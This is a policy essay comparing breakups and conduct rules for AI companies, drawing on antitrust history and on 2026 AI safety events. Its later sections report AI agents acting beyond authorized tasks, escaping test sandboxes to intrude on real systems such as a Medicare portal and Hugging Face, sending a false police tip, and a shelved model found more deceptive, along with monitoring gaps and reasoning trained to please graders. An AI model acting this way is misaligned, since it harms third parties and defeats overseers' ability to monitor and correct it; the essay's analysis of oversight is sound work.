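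Google has appealed this ruling too, and publishers suing it in New York have urged the judge not to delay their trial because of the appeal (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*). The Justice Department may appeal as well. The federal antitrust agencies have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. It is too early to tell whether the conduct rules will work in either Google case. But a government that wants to separate clouds from models probably shouldn't count on antitrust judges, and would need a new law.

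### What happened after mergers

Economists have also studied how divestitures and conduct rules worked out across larger numbers of mergers.

*The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006-2012*, a 2017 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its own antitrust record, covered 89 orders. For 50 of them, FTC staff interviewed the buyers of the divested businesses, their competitors and their customers. For the others, they used questionnaires and records. The staff judged that more than 80 percent of the 50 orders had preserved or restored competition, in some cases after a delay. Divestitures of a complete, running business all succeeded. When companies sold only selected assets, such as a factory or a product line, about 70 percent of the divestitures succeeded.

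A buyer of a whole business gets its staff, suppliers and customers, but a buyer of a product line may need the seller's help for years, and an authority has to monitor that relationship. This suggests that some AI splits would need much less monitoring than others. xAI operated on its own before SpaceX absorbed it, and could probably do so again. Google has built Gemini into its search engine and office software, so a buyer of Gemini would depend on Google for a long time.

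However, the FTC was evaluating its own orders, and nearly all of them required divestitures, so the study can't show that divestitures work better than conduct rules. The economist John Kwoka compared the two directly in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015). He collected published studies of price changes after a few dozen mergers and grouped the mergers by how the authorities had handled them. On average, prices rose after both kinds of remedy, but more after conduct remedies.

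Michael Vita and David Osinski, economists at the FTC, replied that the data could not support such broad conclusions. The sample was small and came from only a few industries, so the average for each type of remedy depended on a handful of mergers. Researchers who combine studies usually give more weight to the more precise estimates, and Kwoka had not. Kwoka has defended his results, but the objection about sample size is hard to answer. Authorities may also choose conduct remedies for different kinds of mergers than structural remedies, in which case prices might have risen more after those mergers whichever remedy was used.

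Kwoka's comparison is therefore weak evidence for divestiture, and it concerns prices. Price increases after a merger appear on customers' bills, but neither study shows how well an authority would detect a skipped safety test under either kind of remedy.

### The court that supervised the Bell System breakup

The breakup of AT&T's Bell System, the national telephone monopoly, took effect in January 1984. Judge Harold Greene, who had approved the settlement, supervised it for the next twelve years.

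Seven regional companies took over local telephone service. The settlement barred them from providing long-distance or information services and from making telephone equipment, and they needed the court's permission for almost any business outside telecommunications. As Hovenkamp explains in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly*, the worry was that the companies would otherwise hide costs in their price-regulated monopolies or use those monopolies to subsidize other businesses.

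The regional companies started asking for exceptions almost immediately, and over the life of the settlement they filed well over a hundred requests, for businesses ranging from real estate to foreign telephone ventures. In 1984 Greene set conditions for approval. A company had to put the new business in a separate subsidiary that borrowed on its own credit, and the company's outside businesses together could bring in no more than 10 percent of its revenue. For the approved businesses, these conditions replaced a strict separation with a milder one, and the Justice Department had to check that the companies complied. By the early 1990s, a request could take several years.

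Greene also had to decide what the bans meant. In 1987 he ruled that the ban on manufacturing equipment included designing it, and the companies fought the ruling until an appeals court upheld it in 1990. Prosecutors won a criminal conviction against one of the companies, NYNEX, for offering a forbidden information service. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1993 because the settlement had not forbidden the service clearly enough.

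A regulator that had separated clouds from models would soon have to decide exactly what the ban covered. Could Nimbus still adapt a customer's model, or sell a translation service built on a small model of its own? Could it design a model only to manage cooling inside its own data centers? The regulator could refuse every exception, which would be simple but would block some harmless and useful activities. If it considered each request instead, it would end up doing much of the work the ban was supposed to avoid.

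The breakup did not end the need for access rules either. Long-distance companies still had to use local lines to reach their customers, so the settlement required the local companies to give all of them equal access, and the Federal Communications Commission regulated what they could charge. A separated cloud company might need less regulation of this kind, because the local companies had monopolies, whereas a developer that dislikes Nimbus's terms can try Amazon or Google. When chips are scarce, though, the other providers may have no spare capacity.

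Whether separation saves on monitoring depends on how much supervision the split company still needs. Suppose that splitting Nimbus costs $300 million once and checking that it stays split costs $5 million a year, while an equal-treatment rule costs the company and the regulator a combined $50 million a year. The split then saves $45 million a year and pays for itself in a little under seven years. But if the separated cloud also needs access and price rules that cost $30 million a year, the saving falls to $15 million a year and the split takes 20 years to pay for itself. Over six years, the length of the Google orders, the split would lose money in both cases. A six-year comparison is somewhat biased toward conduct rules, though, because it leaves out the years after they expire, when the company would still have the incentives that a lasting split removes.

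In 1996, Congress replaced the Bell settlement with a law that removed most of the limits on the local companies. Many economists had doubted that those limits were necessary.

### Can a court manage a breakup?

Rory Van Loo, a law professor, argues in *In Defense of Breakups* (2020) that judges exaggerate the difficulty of breaking up companies. They tend to cite breakups from many decades ago and overlook how routine divestiture has become. Companies often sell or spin off divisions for their own reasons, with help from specialized bankers and consultants, and antitrust agencies supervise sales in merger cases every year. On this view, a court can make the company draw up a plan and have experts check it, so the court does not have to redesign the company by itself.

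Brinkema left Google whole because she thought a breakup would be too complex and too much work for the company, and she criticized the government for not having a buyer ready. The lack of a buyer seems a weak objection, because potential buyers had testified that they were interested but could not commit before examining AdX's books, which is normal in a sale. A court can also avoid the need for a buyer by having the company give shares in the new business to its existing shareholders, as AT&T did in 1984. The two businesses would then have the same owners at first, and for an AI separation the government would need to limit how long that lasted.

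Hovenkamp is more doubtful of breakups, which he thinks can easily miss the actual problem and usually have less predictable effects than a narrow order. If Google's payments to Apple keep competitors out, for example, selling its search engine might only give it a new owner who continues the payments. He also cites a review by the economist Robert Crandall, who argued that most breakups in monopoly cases had failed to improve competition.

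But Hovenkamp does not think all conduct rules are easy to enforce. They work best when a court can stop a practice once and leave the outcome to the market. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on how many college football games could appear on national television. The number soon rose from 89 a year to more than 200, without a court managing the schedule. If a court instead orders a company to supply its competitors, it becomes a regulator, because it has to set the terms and settle the disputes that follow. Hovenkamp accepts that the case for a structural remedy is stronger there.

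This puts Hovenkamp close to Van Loo, at least on computing power. A rule that Nimbus must treat all developers equally is an order to supply competitors, with prices and queues that change every week, so there is a reasonable case for separation under Hovenkamp's test. For safety, the test does not favor separation. Judging whether a developer has tested a model properly would be difficult and never finished, much like judging Microsoft's protocol documentation. But selling the developer's cloud business would not spare the regulator any of that work, because the company that kept the model would still have to test it.

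## How companies get around each kind of rule

Companies usually get around conduct rules by breaking them in ways that are hard to prove. With structural separation, they more often find a legal arrangement that the ban doesn't cover, such as a minority shareholding or an exclusive contract.

### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

In 2009 Live Nation, the largest concert promoter in the United States, agreed to merge with Ticketmaster, the largest ticketing company for major concert venues. A promoter often decides where an artist plays, so the merged company could punish a venue for using another ticketing company by taking its concerts elsewhere. The Justice Department allowed the merger under a consent decree, which a court approved in July 2010. The company promised not to retaliate against venues that chose a competitor, and not to require venues to use Ticketmaster in order to get its concerts.

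According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020), Live Nation broke these promises repeatedly between 2012 and March 2019. When one venue asked for ticketing bids in 2017, a Live Nation promoter threatened at a meeting to withhold concerts unless the venue chose Ticketmaster. The venue chose a competitor that had offered better terms. Live Nation had expected to put on three or four shows a year there but put on none over the next year. At another venue, Ticketmaster's president allegedly warned that the response to losing the contract would be "nuclear," though the executive who reported this expected him to deny it. A third venue had a competitive offer from another company but renewed with Ticketmaster because the threat of retaliation made leaving seem too risky.

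Live Nation denied the allegations. Such allegations are hard to prove because a promoter can have many innocent reasons to skip a venue, such as its size, its price or the route of a tour. A venue that complains also has to give evidence against a company it depends on for concerts. To protect the venues, the Justice Department left their names out of its motion.

Live Nation and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed to extend the decree by five and a half years, to the end of 2025. Most ticketing contracts last three to five years, so nearly every venue would get to choose a ticketing company at least once under the new terms. An independent monitor would watch the company, and the government would need less proof to establish a violation. Live Nation also had to repay the government's costs, which came to millions of dollars according to the department's *Court Enters Judgment That Significantly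 Modifies and Extends Consent Decree* (2020). It paid no fine for the alleged past violations, but each future violation would bring an automatic $1 million penalty, as the department had announced in December 2019. That penalty could still be less than a big arena's ticketing contract was worth to the company.

The Justice Department sued Live Nation in 2024, while the extended decree was still in force, arguing that the 2010 merger had created an illegal monopoly (Axios, *Live Nation and Ticketmaster lose antitrust case*, 2026). Dozens of states joined the suit. The trial began in March 2026, and the department settled a week later. The deal would let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster, extend the ban on retaliation by eight years, limit some exclusive contracts and fees, and require the sale of 13 venues (Houghton, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, 2026). The judge has not yet decided whether to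 approve it.

Most of the states continued the case without the department. On April 15 a jury found Live Nation liable on every antitrust count, including illegal monopolization of ticketing for major concert venues, and found that fans had overpaid by an average of $1.72 per ticket. The company's lawyer had attributed its size to excellence and effort, Fortune (2026) reported. The states now want the judge to order Live Nation to spin off Ticketmaster. A trial on that question could start in February 2027, but Houghton expects appeals to delay any breakup into 2028, which would be eighteen years after the merger.

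The Justice Department argues that its settlement with Live Nation would help artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. That is a reasonable argument for conduct remedies in general, but it is less convincing for Live Nation, which has already had two rounds of conduct rules. AEG (2026), which competes with Live Nation in both promotion and ticketing, told the court that Live Nation's exclusionary conduct had been difficult to detect and correct under both decrees. AEG would benefit from a breakup, but it has also seen the decrees at work more closely than most.

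The jury was deciding whether Live Nation had broken antitrust law, so its verdict doesn't confirm each of the threats alleged in 2020. It does suggest that fifteen years of conduct rules failed to keep ticketing competitive, though ticketing might have been even less competitive without them.

A developer that rents scarce chips from Nimbus would be in much the same position as those venues, and a safety assessor might be too. A developer that disliked the assessor's last report could give the assessor slower access to its next model and say that its staff were busy with the launch.

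### Microsoft's missing browser screen

In Europe, Microsoft broke a simpler rule than the American decree. In December 2009 it settled a case about bundling Internet Explorer with Windows by promising to show European users a screen for choosing a browser. The commitment was binding until 2014. The screen appeared in March 2010, and by November users had downloaded 84 million browsers through it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013).

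From May 2011 until July 2012, Microsoft failed to include the browser choice screen with an updated version of Windows 7, and 15 million people who should have seen it did not. The European Commission said the omission was discovered in July 2012 but did not say who discovered it. It probably wasn't an ordinary user, since people who have never seen a choice screen have no reason to notice that it is missing. Makers of competing browsers had more reason to notice, because they were losing downloads.

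In March 2013 the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, or about €37 for each person who was not shown the browser choice screen. This was the Commission's first fine for breaking a commitment of this kind. The fine could have reached 10 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue, but the Commission gave the company some credit for cooperating.

Microsoft apologized and blamed a technical error, according to MSPoweruser's *European Commission Imposes €561 Million Fine On Microsoft For Technical Error*. If that is true, nobody at the company decided to evade the rule, but the browser choice screen was still missing for 14 months of a five-year commitment. A large fine gives a company a good reason to check its software, but it can't prevent every mistake, so someone also has to check for compliance. In this case, a regulator could have found the problem by setting up a new PC once a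 month.

An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a law requires it to monitor what its models do during internal deployment, and a software update switches the monitoring off for one of its systems. The models would keep working, so the staff who use them might notice nothing. An inspector who occasionally asked for the previous night's monitoring records would find the gap quickly, but a yearly audit of the company's written procedures might miss it.

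### The railroads and their coal

By 1900 six railroads owned 90 percent of America's anthracite, a hard coal. Congress had already banned railroads from discriminating among their customers, but Khan recounts that independent coal companies still could not get enough railroad cars to take their coal to market. Because this conduct rule had not worked, Congress tried structural separation, which companies have also evaded.

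The commodities clause of the Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads, from May 1908, from carrying goods across state lines if they had produced them, owned them or had "any interest, direct or indirect" in them. Goods a railroad needed for its own operations were exempt. The original bill also covered pipelines, but the oil and gas industry persuaded Congress to limit the clause to railroads, and several senators won an exemption for timber.

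The railroads had a fair complaint. As *The Present Status of the Commodities Clause of the Hepburn Act* describes, states had encouraged them for decades to develop the coalfields, and New York and Pennsylvania had set up the Delaware and Hudson Company in 1823 to build a canal from the mines to the Hudson River. The defendants in the government's lawsuits also had a great deal to lose. They carried about four-fifths of the anthracite sold in 1905, and 70 to 75 percent of what they carried came from their own mines or those of their subsidiaries, so they and their subsidiaries produced more than half of the country's anthracite.

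The government argued that the clause required the railroads to give up their mines, including any shares in mining companies. In United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co. (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the clause but read it much more narrowly. A railroad could carry coal from its own mine if it had sold the coal in good faith before loading it. It could also carry coal that belonged to a genuine mining company in which it held shares.

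The Court gave two main reasons for allowing the railroad to hold the shares. First, a shareholder in a mining company doesn't legally own the company's coal, so the railroad had no legal "interest" in it. Second, the Senate had voted down two amendments that would have covered shareholdings, which made it hard to argue that Congress had meant to include them. The Court preferred a narrow reading partly because the government's broader one would have raised the question of whether Congress could regulate mining at all.

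A railroad could now put its mines into a separate company, keep the shares and go on hauling the coal. It would still profit when a competing mine ran short of railroad cars, which was the incentive the law was supposed to remove.

The courts narrowed this loophole over the next decade. In 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a railroad that ran its coal company like one of its own departments. The Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad had set up a coal company to buy its coal at the mouth of the mine, so that the railroad would not own the coal it carried. One of the railroad's vice presidents was president of the coal company, the two businesses shared directors and an office building, and their contract effectively stopped the coal company from dealing with anyone else. In 1915 the Court ruled against this arrangement because the coal company was not free to act as an independent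 buyer.

In 1920 the Court ordered a holding company to separate the railroad and the coal company it owned. Khan notes that the Court had to use antitrust law because the Hepburn Act covered ownership but not contracts. By then the test was how much control one business had over the other. That was harder to get around than a test of who owned the coal, but it required examining each relationship in detail. Some critics doubted that the law had succeeded even then, since railroads still dominated the coal industry. Others partly blamed J.P. Morgan and other large banks, which had found ways to control several interests at once.

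A 1956 law barred any company that controlled two or more banks from owning other kinds of business. It did not cover companies that controlled only one bank. By 1970 the six largest American banks had each used this loophole by forming a one-bank holding company, and Congress had to amend the law.

### Deals between cloud companies and AI developers

A rule that barred cloud companies from owning AI developers could have the same weakness as the commodities clause. Amazon, Google and Microsoft formed close ties with OpenAI and Anthropic without buying either company. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined three of these partnerships using the companies' internal documents. The documents run only to September 2024, and some of the relationships have changed since. Anthropic, for instance, now also rents computing power from SpaceX.

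By the end of 2024, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Amazon's and Google's shares had no voting rights, so neither company controlled Anthropic in the usual sense, but both stood to gain if Anthropic became more valuable. At least two of the partnerships also gave the cloud company a share of revenue.

Much of the money came back to the investors as spending on their cloud services. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service until the model was available on its partner's cloud.

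The partners also exchanged information and staff. Nimbus could only guess a rival's plans from its use of computing power, but one of these cloud companies could see its partner's customer numbers. Another document described such a partnership as a multi-year crystal ball for future infrastructure needs. At least one partner planned to train its own models on the output of the other's models. Some employees spent most of their time working inside the other company, and one of the companies called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation."

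The terms varied by partnership, but together they gave the cloud companies many of the benefits of owning a developer. The FTC staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

A cloud company can also take over a developer's work without acquiring the developer. It hires most of the staff and pays for a license to the models, leaving behind a company with the same name and owners but few of the people who made it valuable. Microsoft made such a deal with the start-up Inflection in 2024. A law that covered only mergers and shareholdings might not apply to these deals. A law against cloud companies developing models would cover the hired team's later work if it defined "developing" broadly enough.

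### What a ban would have to cover

The easiest test for a separation rule is control, which usually means a majority of the votes or some other way of directing the company. This test would miss non-voting shares and ordinary contracts, which can be enough to restore the incentive that the split removed.

In the earlier example, Nimbus could earn $100 million by delaying its rivals' training runs, against an expected penalty of $50 million. Suppose it has since sold its model business but kept a 30 percent non-voting stake. If it delays the rivals, customers who switch bring the model business $200 million in sales and $100 million in profit. Nimbus's share of that profit is $30 million, less than the expected penalty, so the delay isn't worth it.

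Suppose Nimbus also has a contract for 15 percent of the model business's revenue. The contract pays it 0.15 × $200 million = $30 million. That leaves the model business with $70 million in profit, and Nimbus's 30 percent share is $21 million. Nimbus gains $51 million in total, so the delay is profitable again, even though Nimbus has no vote in the model business. A regulator would therefore have to add up all of a cloud company's financial ties to a developer, including any loans the developer has to repay only if it does well.

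Each addition to the rule would also block some useful business.

| What the rule bans | Example it would catch | What it would also block |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a developer | A takeover | Rescue of a failing developer by its cloud provider |
| Any shareholding | Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes in Anthropic | An important source of money for developers; the two stakes brought Anthropic $10.55 billion |
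| Revenue shares | A cut of a partner's model sales | Commissions for selling other companies' models through a cloud |
| Exclusive supply | OpenAI's use of Microsoft as its only cloud provider | Some data centers built for a single customer |
| Shared staff and information | Engineers who work inside a partner company | Technical support and joint chip design |

*Possible bans on ties between cloud companies and AI developers.*

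Jayapal's charter framework would ban cross-shareholdings outright. A ban would be easier to enforce than a limit, but it would block investment that poses little danger. In the example above, a 5 percent limit would reduce Nimbus's gain from its stake to $5 million, well below the expected penalty. But the limit would be hardest on new developers. A cloud company could still put $25 billion into a developer worth $500 billion, but only $50 million into one worth $1 billion. Established developers can also raise money elsewhere more easily, so a strict limit might protect them from the newcomers that supporters of separation want to help.

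Exclusivity needs a careful definition too. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. OpenAI needed the machine, and the arrangement did not by itself stop OpenAI from buying computing power elsewhere. A promise to use no other provider is more worrying because it makes the developer dependent on one company. A rule could ban such promises while still letting a provider reserve machines for one customer. However, a developer that commits to a large enough purchase may have no money left for a second provider.

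Regulators could discover these arrangements more easily than threats made at a meeting, because billion-dollar partnerships involve written contracts, which a law could require companies to file. FTC staff obtained such contracts through compulsory orders and published their findings a year after the agency issued the orders. The railroads' coal companies were not secret either, but the law allowed them, or seemed to, until a court ruled otherwise. A separation law for AI would therefore need a regulator with the power to treat a new kind of deal as ownership without waiting for Congress or a series of court cases. That power would also make it harder to predict which investments were legal, which would deter some investors.

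A law meant to keep assessors independent might forbid a developer to own shares in its assessor or to pay it for a favorable result. The developer could still give the assessor free computing time, buy unrelated consulting from it, or offer its best testers jobs after the next report. Some of this would be hard to ban, since an assessor needs computing power to run its tests and there are few experts to hire. A public fund could pay for the computing time, and the law could make testers wait before taking a job at a developer. The wait would make it harder for assessors to recruit, because testers could not move straight to a better-paid job.

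## How AI companies have kept their safety rules so far

The long record of conduct rules in software and ticketing mostly concerns competition. The record on AI safety is short, and it mostly covers rules that the companies promised to follow or wrote for themselves. Binding law is even newer, since California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included having people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangers, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their promises, and they faced no penalty for breaking them.

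Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later did some of that checking in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. They then searched documents that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator. They did not count news reports or leaks.

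The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent, or 8 points out of a possible 48 (three indicators for each of 16 companies). Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points there.

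A score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company with excellent security has good reason to keep the details private, and only one of the eight commitments asked for public reports. Some signatories do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. Scores could also be too high, because a company can publish a good policy that its staff ignore. The scores don't show whether the commitments changed anything, since OpenAI might have run the same tests without signing.

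The study is more useful as a criticism of how the White House designed the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show a company had kept them, fit each company's role in the industry, and require a public report after, say, six months. The White House accord of September 2026 has at least led to deadlines.

### The companies' own frameworks

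The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, regularly grades nine leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the institute found in its latest index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain red lines. These promises were probably among the most expensive to keep.

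But companies have sometimes kept to their frameworks even when doing so hurt their business. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, although no law required it to. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

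This is the best evidence so far that a developer can judge its own model harshly. But it is one case, and it happened while California was investigating the company over an earlier accident, when another failure would have been very embarrassing. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. Outsiders can't tell how many other models narrowly passed the same tests.

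### METR's reviews of Anthropic

More detail is available about Anthropic because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of its risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to cause or contribute to a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review seems to have had some effect.

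In its next report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In October, METR published its assessment of that estimate, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

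Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." The withheld examples suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

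That last doubt matters most for the future because, as models become more capable, Anthropic will have to rely less on their limited abilities and more on noticing when they misbehave. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several reasons from the company's own report to worry about this. In one case, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without any monitoring. During training, Anthropic had also let grading influence the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehavior.

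Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, a program that screens for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier. This is very similar to Microsoft's missing browser screen, except that no competitor was losing business because of the gap, so none had that reason to notice it.

METR had much better access for its next reviews. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, as well as company hardware and a workspace, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, but it could still redact non-public information.

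METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

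The explanation is plausible, and anyone worried about a race should want some of those secrets kept. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what they are taking on trust. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

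In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed the August report's conclusions about automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company's policy calls for more caution. On November 10, five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended share-listing filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

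Anthropic set the threshold and made the first judgment of whether its models had crossed it. METR could disagree in public, which is a real check, but it could not make Anthropic act on its objections.

### How long disclosure took

Outsiders can see very little of how a developer tests its models, but they can often find out when it reported an accident. In 2026, several AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) got into real computer systems without permission.

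| Incident | Developer | Who noticed it | Who disclosed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal, June 19 | OpenAI | OpenAI, by August 12 | OpenAI told the agency on September 10 |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI some days later |
| Three intrusions during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic on July 30 |
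| A fourth intrusion, from January | Anthropic | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic by September 9 |
| Unsanctioned actions in a British government test | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | The institute on August 4 |

*Selected AI incidents of 2026 and their disclosure.*

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Agents from an OpenAI hacking test attacked it for about two and a half days, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts their number at roughly 700. Hugging Face, a technology company that knew what to look for, detected the intrusion and stopped it. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

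OpenAI notified the Australian government of a breach at least four weeks after recording it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, broke into a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

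The total delay was 83 days, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable," as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then waited at least 29 days to tell the victim. If they had applied, a 15-day deadline like California's would have saved about two weeks, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have saved almost four. Finding the breach on the day it happened could have saved nearly eight weeks. The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia took a day and a half to notice OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent.

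Anthropic found its first three intrusions by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In each case Claude had been told it was working in a simulation, but an error in an outside partner's setup had connected it to the internet. The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and that they contained a fourth intrusion, which was seven months old. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

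In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and that in 9 of 43 runs the model did things outside the test that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on October 23, eleven weeks after the institute's report.

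On October 9, Anthropic had also disclosed several smaller incidents on real websites. In one, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," Fortune reported. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes it harder for the company to learn how its models behave online.

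These disclosures make OpenAI and Anthropic look worse than companies that published nothing. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean nothing had happened there. CNN reported in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and Google confirmed one in September. If the most open companies attract the most criticism and lawsuits, a voluntary system gives the others a reason to keep quiet.

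### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what regulators and outside evaluators learn about a developer comes from its staff. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

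The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Without the investigation's findings, it is hard to say who is right. A developer needs to protect its secrets, and even a well-meaning safety researcher can be careless with them. But if OpenAI's staff now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, the evaluator will learn less, whatever the true reason for the dismissals. SB 53 might not protect staff who speak to METR, because its whistleblower protection covers reports to the Attorney General and METR is a private organization. A law that relies on outside assessors probably also needs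 to protect the employees who talk to them.

### Enforcement so far

No company appears to have been penalized yet under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. This is partly because the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the state concluded that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). KQED explains that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A report would have gone to the state's emergency office, not to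 the public. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September he was saying that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in choosing it over the broader SB 1047.

State governments have therefore turned to older laws. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack and warned that it might have broken consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on September 30, then sued on November 16.

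The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Bonta alleges in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs for weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish, breaking them could violate that law too.

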